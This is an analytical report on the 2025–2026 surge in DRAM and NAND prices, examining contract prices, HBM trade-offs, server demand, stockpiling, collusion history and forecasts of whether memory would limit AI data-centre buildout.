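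Contracts caused part of this slowdown. Long-term agreements for server memory often set a price range, and *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported in October that these ranges were keeping some sellers' increases below the market average. By December, price ceilings covered about half of all DRAM bought, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Average prices can therefore level off while buyers without such contracts are still short of memory.

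Compounded, the increases put the conventional DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 at 5.0 to 5.7 times its level a year earlier. This estimate uses TrendForce's forecasts for the second and third quarters instead of actual increases. If the fourth-quarter forecast holds, the multiple will be 5.5 to 6.6.

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

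TrendForce's own price series is more reliable than the higher estimates in press reports it collected. In October, Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) relayed those reports, which put the increases at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. Increases that large would bring the price to 7.0 to 7.5 times its level a year earlier. But DDR memory revenue rose only about sixfold over that year, according to Counterpoint, so DDR shipments would have to have fallen by 15 to 20%. Such a fall is hard to believe when makers were giving server DDR5 priority.

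### More money for slightly more memory

Counterpoint estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was close to $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier, and that shipments in bits grew by about 4% from the previous quarter, according to TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Because the two growth rates cover different periods, they can't be combined to calculate how much the average price rose.

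The correct sum needs a year's growth in shipments. Micron had expected the industry's shipments to grow by around 20% in 2026. If they grew that much over the year to the third quarter, the average price rose by a factor of

4.69 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 3.9.

With growth of only 10%, the answer would be 4.3. Either way the average price of DRAM roughly quadrupled.

For the third quarter alone, 박 cites a TrendForce estimate that revenue grew 24.5%. Counterpoint put shipment growth at 4%, which implies that the average price rose about 20% from the second quarter. Volume had contributed even less to revenue growth earlier in the year. First-quarter revenue grew 81%, and Evertiq (2026) had reported a forecast that the combined price of conventional DRAM and HBM would rise 80–85%. If prices rose that much, shipments grew little or not at all. In the second quarter, revenue rose 59.5% while the volume of bits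 grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

TrendForce's revenue figures rise from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, a multiple of 4.65, which is very close to Counterpoint's. Buyers paid about $150 billion more that quarter than a year earlier, for perhaps a fifth more memory.

The average price rose less than the price of conventional DRAM because the average includes HBM, which makers had mostly sold in advance at fixed prices. Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimates that DDR revenue rose 500% on the year and LPDDR revenue nearly 400%, while HBM revenue nearly doubled. By these estimates, total revenue grew 4.69-fold, so HBM's share of it fell by more than half.

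Counterpoint's average for the quarter was $1.90 per gigabit. At the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, memory modules for servers cost about $1 per gigabit, though TechRadar points out that this is not quite the same measure. Many buyers paid far more than the average. The $48 DDR5 chip cost $3 per gigabit, and in October an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for personal computers cost $27.50, or about $3.40 per gigabit. Buyers were paying more per bit for DDR4 than for DDR5, its faster replacement, which suggests that makers had cut DDR4 production faster than customers could redesign their products.

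### OpenAI, full order books and the end of Crucial

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix as part of Stargate, its programme for building data centres. The two makers were to expand production, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That was 40% of world capacity, then about 2.25 million wafers a month, which led to headlines that OpenAI had taken 40% of the world's DRAM.

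OpenAI had not bought this memory. A letter of intent normally records a plan and leaves the purchase to a later contract, and this announcement gave no price or minimum order. A South Korean official then said the target of 900,000 wafers a month was for 2029. If world capacity grew by 5% a year until then, it would reach about 2.7 million wafers a month, and OpenAI's target would be a third of that. This would still be an extraordinary share for one customer, but OpenAI could not have been receiving that many wafers in the winter of 2025.

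A year later the competition between OpenAI and other buyers was out in the open. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that personal computers were tying up a large part of the scarce supply of DRAM, and called this "quite terrible". Altman met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin two days after the podcast's release. By 11 November 2026 neither company had reported a supply deal from that visit, according to TechRadar. (Altman later complained that people had taken the remark out of context.)

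The letters of intent may still have pushed prices up by frightening other buyers into ordering early. But they can't have started the change in the market, because TrendForce was already raising its forecasts of server demand three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. TrendForce attributed its October revision to growing orders from hyperscalers.

On 29 October, the day of that revision, SK Hynix declared its 2026 memory virtually sold out. For conventional memory, this meant that customers had asked for everything the makers planned to produce, but not that they had all signed contracts at fixed prices. In January the large cloud companies and server makers of North America and China were still negotiating their annual agreements, and TrendForce expected their competition for the limited supply to raise server DRAM prices by around 90% in a single quarter. These unsettled prices help to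 explain why forecasts made at the start of a quarter kept turning out too low.

On 3 December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand of memory modules and solid-state drives. Deliveries to shops would end in February 2026. Micron said AI data centres had caused a surge in demand, so it wanted to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets.

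The closure was the most visible event of the shortage for people who build their own computers. Micron could sell the same wafers to other customers, so it did not reduce the world's supply of memory. By early December, the forecast increase in the quarter's contract price had already reached 45–50%. The closure was a result of rising prices, and it made things worse mainly for buyers who depended on shops.

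### HBM and the factories nobody built

The usual explanation for the price rise is that makers moved wafers to HBM, but they had been doing so since 2023, and TrendForce knew this when it forecast lower prices in September 2025. The shift did reduce the number of bits makers could produce, because a wafer yields fewer bits of HBM than of other DRAM. HBM was taking about a fifth of DRAM wafers by September 2026.

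A rough calculation also suggests that HBM is too small to account for the whole rise. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each 1% increase in price reduces purchases by 0.2%. For the price to settle at 5.3 times its old level, buyers must want, at the old price,

5.3^0.2 ≈ 1.4

times what the makers can supply, a gap of 40%. If makers had turned every HBM wafer back into conventional DRAM, supply would have gone from 80 units to 100, an increase of 25%. So HBM would explain a good part of the gap but not all of it, and many of those wafers had gone to HBM well before prices rose. The result depends on the assumed 0.2, which is only an illustration. If buyers were even less sensitive to price, at about 0.13, the HBM wafers alone would be enough.

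By mid-2026, HBM was no longer clearly a better business than conventional DRAM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM sold for nearly the same price but cost about three times as much to make. Counterpoint reported that HBM prices had fallen over the year to the second quarter while conventional DRAM prices surged, according to GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows* (2026). Over the same year, the share of DRAM revenue held by SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier, fell from 39% to 26%.

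These figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate given earlier that HBM cost five times as much per bit as DDR5 in August 2026. Hwang's prices from late October are much closer to TechInsights' account, with DRAM at about $2 per gigabit and HBM4 heading towards $4. At a trade ratio of three to one, HBM has to sell for three times the price of ordinary DRAM, or $6 per gigabit, to bring in the same revenue per wafer. TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027 is $3 to $5.50, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

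At these prices, a maker that cared only about 2026 revenue would have moved wafers out of HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix did give their flexible capacity to DDR5, as Wang reported in July. Contracts they had already signed better explain why they kept making HBM, and they may also have wanted to keep Nvidia as a customer for when ordinary memory gets cheap again.

Any explanation must also include the lack of new factories. If the makers had started building in 2023, those factories would have been running by 2025 or 2026, and the extra orders would have led to more chips rather than a fivefold rise in price. But this too was common knowledge in September 2025, and it explains only why supply could not grow to meet the extra orders, not why those orders came.

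### Server memory

Orders for server memory changed that autumn. In October 2025, TrendForce expected server shipments to grow by only about 4% in 2026, but it expected each server to have much more memory because hyperscalers were upgrading to systems that could run very large models.

Evertiq reported that in early 2026 hyperscalers went from buying mostly AI-specific servers to also buying general-purpose servers, which have no AI accelerators. It attributed the change to hyperscalers running AI for customers on a large scale and no longer mainly training it. This extended the shortage from the most expensive server modules to modules of many sizes.

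AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using other software, also increase demand for ordinary DRAM, because much of their work runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), which use it. Counterpoint says that AI data centres used to have four GPUs for every CPU and now have two, and that the ratio may approach one to one. In racks built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. An operator that went from four GPUs per CPU to two and also adopted these racks would need almost six times as much ordinary DRAM per GPU, though few data centres will have made both changes at once.

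Revenue data support a boom in server memory as the explanation better than an HBM squeeze, since both would raise DDR5 prices but only the boom accounts for the additional orders. North American cloud companies kept ordering server modules in the third quarter of 2026 even after they had settled multi-year agreements, according to 박. In the fourth quarter, makers increased the share of smaller server modules in their output but still could not meet demand. They were short of components and of packaging and testing capacity, 蘇 reported, and could not quickly change what they made in the earlier stages of production.

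TrendForce (2026) reported that hyperscalers also accepted higher prices to secure supply, which forced other customers to match those prices or lose their allocations. A phone maker's contract price for DRAM could therefore double in a quarter even when phone sales were weak.

### Stockpiling

Some of the demand was for memory that buyers did not yet need. TrendForce noted in February 2026 that buyers were stockpiling solid-state drives for data centres. By July, computer makers held so many drives that they were resisting further price increases. Data-centre operators were also accumulating drives, because a CPU shortage was delaying the servers meant to use them. TrendForce expected these operators to add to their stocks of server DRAM in the second half of the year.

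There is less sign of stockpiling in the early months, when DRAM prices rose fastest. Even large computer makers with guaranteed allocations saw their DRAM stocks shrink in that period. Phone makers had used up their cheap memory by the autumn of 2026 and were ordering cautiously. Customers that place the same order with two suppliers can push up prices without receiving any extra memory to stockpile, but memory makers were trying to judge each customer's real needs before allocating supply.

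Stockpiling therefore appears to have enlarged the price rise rather than started it, and it may make high prices last longer. In October 2026 computer makers were still buying actively despite weak sales of their own, because they expected less DRAM to be available in 2027. If they are wrong, they can stop ordering for a while and use what they have, which is how several earlier booms ended.

### Restraint and collusion

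Another possible explanation is that the makers kept supply short on purpose. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all lost money on memory chips in 2023, and each knows that a rush to expand would bring prices down. They could limit supply without an agreement, because each would find it more profitable to hold back if it expected the other two to do the same.

TechInsights expects the DRAM makers to generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, some 65% more than in the entire previous decade. Samsung alone made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, in the third quarter. But a sudden rise in demand would produce the same profits in a fully competitive industry, so they don't help to decide between the two explanations.

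There is direct evidence that the large makers cut production of older, cheaper kinds of memory. LaPedus's *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* reports that Counterpoint linked the first shortages, in the third quarter of 2025, to these makers' cuts in older DRAM. In July 2026, TrendForce wrote of "disciplined production cuts" in the DRAM used in televisions and similar products. The makers were moving that capacity to server memory, so the cuts show that they preferred richer customers, but not that they produced less memory in total.

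In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cited unnamed industry sources who said that manufacturers were still restricting shipments and expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters. The sources were more likely describing what was left for smaller customers after the hyperscalers had taken their share than forecasting total output, since TrendForce expected total DRAM shipments to rise in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity and moved to finer processes.

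TrendForce found suppliers' inventories at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, which is evidence against the makers having held back finished chips. They could still have limited supply by not building factories, but it is almost impossible to tell from outside whether a company didn't build because it was losing money or because it wanted a shortage. Micron's own explanation is that its new factories could not deliver for years.

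DRAM makers are easily suspected of collusion because they have fixed prices before. The US Department of Justice prosecuted a conspiracy that ran from 1999 to 2002, in which suppliers shared information and coordinated the prices they charged large computer makers. Samsung pleaded guilty and paid a $300 million fine, and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, paid $185 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined the participants €331 million for conduct between 1998 and 2002.

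Collusion is difficult to prove from prices and output alone, as a later case shows. American buyers sued the same three companies in 2018, arguing that they had limited supply in parallel during the price rise of the previous two years. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2022 because the buyers had not alleged enough to suggest an actual agreement. Companies do not break US antitrust law by watching one another and independently reaching the same decision.

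Changes in market share fit competition somewhat better than a cartel. Samsung's share of DRAM revenue rose from 33% to 38% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while SK Hynix and Micron both lost share. The Chinese maker CXMT went from 5% to 9% of a market whose revenue had grown nearly fivefold, so its own revenue rose roughly eightfold. Taiwanese makers took over orders for older DRAM, and the largest of them, Nanya, increased its revenue by 60% in one quarter. None of these smaller companies could expand fast enough to bring the price down, but their growth limits how long the big three could deliberately sustain a shortage.

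### NAND flash

NAND flash prices rose about as much and as fast as DRAM prices, but most of the explanations for DRAM don't apply to NAND. HBM contains no NAND, so the trade ratio is irrelevant. NAND also has more large suppliers than DRAM. Kioxia, SanDisk and China's YMTC compete with the three big DRAM makers, and Counterpoint Research (2026) described a close race among four of the six for third place. This competition makes tacit restraint harder to sustain, though not impossible.

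TrendForce raised its forecast for the increase in NAND prices in the first quarter of 2026 from 33–38% to 55–60%. It then forecast increases of 70–75% for the second quarter, 10–15% for the third and 15–20% for the fourth. If prices rose by the midpoint of each range, they would be about three times their late 2025 level by the third quarter.

For NAND, unlike DRAM, Counterpoint gives price and volume over the same year. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that revenue in the third quarter was up about 400% on the year and shipments in bits were up 14%. The average price therefore rose by a factor of

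5.0 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 4.4.

Some of that increase reflects the makers' shift towards enterprise solid-state drives, the costlier kind used in data centres. The shift contributed to a rise of a little over 20% in SK Hynix's average NAND price in the third quarter, when its shipments were roughly flat. YMTC, which sells little to server makers, shipped 16% of the world's NAND bits but earned only 13% of the revenue.

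The demand came from AI inference, which means running trained models for users and needs large amounts of fast storage. North American hyperscalers had been sharply increasing their orders for enterprise drives since late 2025. Some makers were also converting parts of their NAND lines to DRAM because DRAM was more profitable. These conversions are slow, so in the short run they probably did more to keep NAND output from growing than to reduce it. TrendForce said that further increases in output could come only from gradual improvements in the manufacturing process.

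The DRAM shortage limited the supply of drives in a second way, because many solid-state drives contain a DRAM chip. In mid-2026, the makers did not have enough DRAM to build enough of the smaller, high-performance enterprise models.

The consumer NAND market weakened well before the data-centre market. By the third quarter of 2026, flash storage for phones had become relatively plentiful, and makers of memory cards and USB drives were buying little because they couldn't pass on their costs. In October, the contract price of a standard 128-gigabit chip stayed at $30.61 after 21 months of increases. That month, TrendForce forecast that overall NAND prices would rise faster in the fourth quarter than in the third.

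## Early 2026: forecasts that memory would limit the AI buildout

By January 2026 nearly everyone in the industry agreed that memory was scarce, but forecasters disagreed about how this would affect AI. Some expected a firm limit on the amount of AI hardware the world could build. Others expected construction to slow, or to continue as planned but cost more. The most optimistic view was that the largest AI firms could keep growing until 2030 by taking a bigger share of the chips.

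Many of these forecasts measure the buildout in gigawatts. One gigawatt of AI capacity is the hardware that draws a gigawatt of power when it runs. Dylan Patel said this much capacity cost roughly $50 billion to build in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, his March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

### The 15-gigawatt cap

Martin Alderson, who blogs about software and AI, argued in January 2026 that the world was heading for a severe shortage of computing power. His use of tokens had grown about 50-fold in three years as he moved from chatbots to coding agents, and he expected others to follow. Data-centre owners could install gas turbines where the power grid was weak, but he saw no similar workaround for the memory shortage. He cited a note from the investment bank Macquarie estimating that the current supply of DRAM would support only 15 gigawatts of AI infrastructure.

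Alderson did not say what period Macquarie's 15-gigawatt estimate covered, and it might be one year or two. For his own calculations in January, he assumed 7.5 gigawatts in each of 2026 and 2027. In a second post, in March, he called the estimate a "hard cap" that would last "until 2027", and expected relief when new factories opened in 2028. Taken literally, that wording puts all 15 gigawatts in 2026. Macquarie's analyst Daniel Kim wrote on 6 January that he saw no clear solution to the shortage through 2028, but *Should I buy even now?*, Korea Economic Daily's account of his note, contains no gigawatt figure.

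It fails a comparison with HBM output in either case. Alderson equated 7.5 gigawatts with 2 million of Nvidia's GB200s, or 3.75 kilowatts each. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module of one CPU and two GPUs, and the power figure fits such a module, since a rack of 36 draws roughly 130 kilowatts. Fifteen gigawatts would then be 4 million modules, with 8 million GPUs. A rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM for its 72 GPUs, by Epoch AI's figures, which is 186 gigabytes per GPU:

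8 million × 186 GB ≈ 1.5 billion GB

The newer GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU. If it drew the same power, 15 gigawatts would need 2.3 billion gigabytes. Both results are probably too high, because some of the power goes to cooling, networking and storage instead of GPUs.

In December 2025, TrendForce estimated that cloud companies would use 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory in 2026. Dolphin Research, which writes for investors, forecast 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about 4.2 billion gigabytes.

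Memory makers often count in gigabits, and mistaking gigabits for gigabytes would make these figures eight times too large, but Nvidia's sales rule out that mistake. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, which together contain 0.8 billion gigabytes of HBM. If Dolphin Research had meant gigabits, demand in all of 2026 would be only 0.5 billion gigabytes, less than those racks already contain.

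| Type of GPU | HBM for 15 GW | Share of 3.0 billion GB | Share of 4.2 billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.5 billion GB | 50% | 35% |
| GB300 | 2.3 billion GB | 77% | 55% |

One year's HBM would therefore equip between 20 and 42 gigawatts. If the 15-gigawatt cap covered two years, it would be too low by a factor of at least 2.6, even if HBM output did not grow in 2027.

The volume forecasts also have weaknesses. TrendForce's figure includes some GDDR7, a graphics memory, so the HBM part is smaller. Dolphin Research estimated demand rather than output, and thought the supply of AI chips and packaging would limit that demand, which is nearly the opposite of Alderson's view.

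Counting wafers gives a similar result. Patel said a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, so 15 gigawatts would need 2.55 million. World capacity was to reach 1.955 million wafers a month in 2026, or 23.5 million a year, according to Wccftech's *AI sparks a DRAM supercycle after years of stagnation*. (The reports about OpenAI's letters of intent implied a somewhat larger total.) Fifteen gigawatts would take 11% of the 23.5 million. HBM's actual share was about 20%, enough for 28 gigawatts at Patel's rate. SK Hynix alone was making around 160,000 wafers of HBM a month, according to EMSNow's *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch*, enough for 11 gigawatts a year at the same rate.

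Ordinary DRAM, which Macquarie's estimate also covered, is far more plentiful than HBM and so less likely to be the limit. Each GB200 module has 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X for its CPU, according to PC Gamer's *Dell's CEO reckons that the total memory demand from the entire AI market in 2028 will be 625x bigger*. Four million modules would need 1.9 billion gigabytes of it, more than they need of HBM. Counterpoint's revenue and average price for the third quarter of 2026 imply that makers were shipping about 50 billion gigabytes of all DRAM a year, so the modules would take 4%. General-purpose servers would add to this, but hardly enough to lower the limit to 15 gigawatts.

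The number makes more sense as an estimate of growth. If DRAM output rises 20% in a year, the increase is equivalent to about 3.9 million wafers. If AI got two-thirds of the increase and no other buyer gave up any memory, AI companies could build about 15 gigawatts more than the year before. Macquarie may have meant something like this, but it would not be a cap on the total, and phone and computer makers could still lose some of their existing supply.

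In his March post, Alderson cited signs that the shortage had arrived. Anthropic's service had suffered repeated outages, and the company had lowered the default effort of its Opus 4.6 model and removed some older models from its coding tool, Claude Code. A large model on Alibaba's cloud was producing only 6 tokens a second. These signs are good evidence that some companies lacked computing power, but they don't show that memory was the reason. Patel attributed Anthropic's trouble to its decision to sign fewer contracts for computing capacity than OpenAI because it feared bankruptcy if revenue fell short.

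Alderson said he could be wrong if chips that use SRAM instead of HBM became popular, or if models became much more efficient. Either change would reduce the effect of a cap. The forecast would be wrong if the world installed more than 15 gigawatts, and Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 in the United States alone.

### Clean rooms first, then EUV machines

Patel forecast that memory would slow the buildout but not stop it. Packaging had been the bottleneck a few years earlier, followed by power and data centres, but companies could expand all three fairly quickly. Amazon had built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years.

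The delay was even longer for memory, because makers waited for prices to rise before they built. Patel said the growing memory needs of reasoning models took about a year to show up in prices, and makers took another three to six months to start building. Construction would take two more years, so he expected no significant new clean rooms until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, a maker that bought more machines would have nowhere to put them. Makers were getting more capacity out of existing buildings, and Micron had bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

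Patel expected extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method for printing the finest patterns on a chip, to become the limit instead from 2028 or 2029. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It could build about 70 a year in early 2026, and Patel thought it would reach little more than 100 a year by 2030.

To turn machines into gigawatts, he counted how many times a wafer must pass through one. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, each with 20 EUV layers:

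55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The DRAM and a small number of 5-nanometre wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Memory accounts for roughly 40% of the passes, even though a DRAM wafer needs only about five of them, because there are so many DRAM wafers. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounded this to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt built per year. The industry had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026, and he expected about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 were used for AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts a year.

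That ceiling would still allow rapid growth. Going from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 200 in 2030 would mean growth of 78% a year, and reaching 100, with half the machines left for other products, would mean 50%. Worldwide growth would be slower, because the 20 gigawatts covers only the United States. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, and Patel pointed out that this would take only about a quarter of the 200. Computing power would grow faster than gigawatts, because each generation of chips does more work with the same electricity.

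The EUV forecast depends on ASML and its suppliers expanding slowly for years. The machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the gigawatt itself, so chipmakers could afford to pay ASML far more to expand faster. Patel answered that the machines contain extremely complex parts, such as the mirrors and lenses from the German firm Zeiss, and that the suppliers did not believe demand would reach that scale. He also left out improvements in the machines, which had more than doubled in capability since the early models. 3D DRAM could ease the shortage by stacking memory cells vertically, which would yield many more bits from each EUV pass. Makers planned it for around the end of the decade. The forecast would be wrong if ASML shipped well over 100 machines a year before 2030 or if 3D DRAM came early.

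Patel's arguments about the years before 2028 are also in tension. He argued that chipmakers could no longer shift much capacity from phones and computers to AI, because Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But he also said that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, and he predicted that phone sales would collapse and free up DRAM for AI. The second argument is stronger for memory, because so much DRAM still went to consumer devices in early 2026 that AI companies could get much more of it by paying higher prices.

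The reserve was shrinking faster for processors. Makers of many kinds of chip were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at the same time, and TSMC had been slow to expand. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. More HBM would not have produced more accelerators without the processor dies to go with it, so memory was one of at least two limits in 2026.

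Other forecasters broadly agreed with Patel that relief could not come before 2028, but they differed on how long it would take after that. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a February forecast for clients of the research firm Gartner, expected DRAM to stay tight through 2030. In April TechInsights (2026), in *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close*, predicted that the imbalance would end late in the decade. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, thought 2028 was the likely turning point because a new wave of factories would be starting production. By October Micron was projecting that shortages would worsen through 2028, according to Morales (2026) in *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*.

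The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, also expected a delay. In April it published *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The IEA wrote in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had developed over the previous six months and would last until at least the end of 2027. The starting date is wrong, since SK Hynix and Micron had been selling out of HBM since early 2024. The new development in those six months was the surge in the price of ordinary DRAM.

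The IEA described memory as one of several bottlenecks, and the quickest to resolve. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of its report, gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. The agency thought these shortages would limit how fast data centres could expand in the near term. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, also from the IEA, still forecast that AI-focused data centres would triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. If they grew much faster than that in 2026 and 2027, the IEA would have overestimated the bottlenecks.

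### Sixty percent of demand

Nikkei Asia reported that memory makers would meet only 60% of demand by the end of 2027, which became one of the most repeated figures of the shortage. News sites disagreed about which memory the figure covered. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* applied it to HBM, while Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* applied it to all DRAM.

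The growth rates in the same coverage do not fit a gap of that size. Makers needed to raise output by about 12% a year to close the gap, and Counterpoint expected only 7.5%, as TechSpot relayed. After two years of that,

(1.075 ÷ 1.12)² ≈ 0.92,

so supply would reach 92% of what was needed. To get from 60% to 100% in two years, makers would have to raise output by 29% a year even if demand stood still. The 12% may refer to wafers, with finer manufacturing processes adding more bits to each one, but even then a shortfall of 4.5 points a year cannot produce a 40% gap.

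Memory makers were already filling only about 60% of orders. In December 2025 Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from its key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. In January the South Korean broker KB Securities estimated that major customers were getting 60% of the DRAM they wanted, and 50% of the server DRAM, Asia Business Daily reported. The 60% forecast for 2027 therefore implied that the shortage would not ease for two years.

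Unfilled orders are also a poor measure of a shortage, because a customer that expects to receive 60% of its order has a reason to order more than it needs. Gartner's *Forecast* (Pant, 2026) gave a far lower estimate, a 6.3% undersupply of DRAM in 2026, with prices up 125%. If the higher price closed that gap, buyers cut their purchases by only about 0.08% for each 1% increase in price. Both estimates could describe the same market, since one counts what customers requested and the other counts the shortfall that remained after Gartner's own adjustments for supply and demand.

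Long-range forecasts of memory demand were even more uncertain. Dell's chief executive predicted that AI would need 625 times as much memory in 2028 as in 2022. PC Gamer redid the calculation assuming less memory per accelerator, 7.2 times that of an H100, and got 180 times. Changing that one assumption reduced the result by a factor of 3.5. The first result implies that demand grows 2.9-fold a year and the second 2.4-fold. Dolphin Research estimated that HBM supply was growing by 60% or more in 2026, so demand would grow faster than supply in both cases.

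### Token demand and computing capacity

In a May 2026 study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI compared how many tokens the world's chips could produce with how many tokens people wanted.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks were running Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model whose bandwidth needs it had calculated. These racks had about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI set a minimum speed of 35 tokens a second for each user, about the slowest that people find acceptable. It also assumed that operators use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This raises a rack's total output by 60 to 100%.

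After correcting for the inefficiency of real systems, Epoch AI estimated that one GB200 rack could produce 400,000 tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens. Adding up all the racks gave these totals:

| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, the growth rate of AI chips' arithmetic speed. The chips' total memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so Epoch AI expected arithmetic speed to limit capacity growth over the long run.

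The study therefore weakly supports the idea that memory would limit AI. It extrapolated past growth without examining whether memory makers could supply enough HBM to sustain it. If they could not, capacity would grow more slowly than 3.4-fold. But the crunch Epoch AI described would occur even if they could, because demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year.

Epoch AI had no direct measure of demand. Google had said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research newsletter Exponential View estimated 5 billion for all providers. Both totals had been rising about tenfold a year, and both appear to include prompts as well as answers. If eight-ninths of Google's tokens were in prompts, its answers came to about 130 million tokens a second, which the Nvidia racks could have produced easily.

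The other estimate started from software engineers. Some at Apple could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all of those used as much as the people at Meta or Apple,

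14 million × 1 million to 25 million ≈ 14 to 350 trillion tokens a day,

or roughly 200 million to 4 billion a second.

These figures are a weak basis for a forecast. The $300 at Apple is a spending limit, and most engineers do not work for companies that can afford that much. The tenfold growth rate counts all tokens equally, although a short search summary from a small model needs far less computing than a page of code from a large one. If much of the growth came from small models, demand for computing power grew much less than tenfold. Falling prices also encouraged people to use more, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it could not separate this effect from the growth that would have happened at constant prices.

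Even if both growth rates are right, the date of the crunch is very uncertain. The ratio of demand to supply would grow by a factor of 2.9 (10 ÷ 3.4) each year. If demand started at 4 billion tokens a second and capacity at 6 billion, the figure for medium-length prompts, demand would overtake supply in less than five months. If demand started at 200 million and capacity at 20 billion, it would take more than four years. With the longest prompts, the higher estimate of demand was already eight times capacity. Alderson had assumed that 2 million GB200s would produce 500 million tokens a second, which is close to Epoch AI's result for the longest prompts on a similar amount of hardware. His estimate that 7.5 gigawatts could serve only about 30 million heavy users is therefore pessimistic.

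Prices are a better sign of a crunch than token counts. The rent on older chips normally falls when a much better chip comes out. Patel explained that the H100, which cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run, rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. If newer chips were plentiful, it would be worth about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But in early 2026 some AI labs were signing two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40. Buyers would not pay that much for old chips if they could get enough new ones. Epoch AI predicted that the price of tokens from the largest models would also rise and that everyday users would move to smaller models. If the price of using a large model of constant size kept falling, that would count against Epoch AI's forecast.

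### The same buildout at a higher price

Gartner forecast that AI companies would outbid other buyers for scarce memory, raising the cost of each data centre and leaving less memory for everyone else. Pant expected a "massive reallocation of wafers toward AI server memory" in 2026, which would reduce the memory going into phones and personal computers by 7%. Gartner expected DRAM revenue to grow 151% and prices to rise 125%, which implies that makers would ship about 12% more bits, with servers taking 38% of them.

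Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that memory would make up about 30% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis expected the share to rise further in 2027. Patel noted that part of the money goes to Nvidia because the company adds its own profit margin to the memory in its products.

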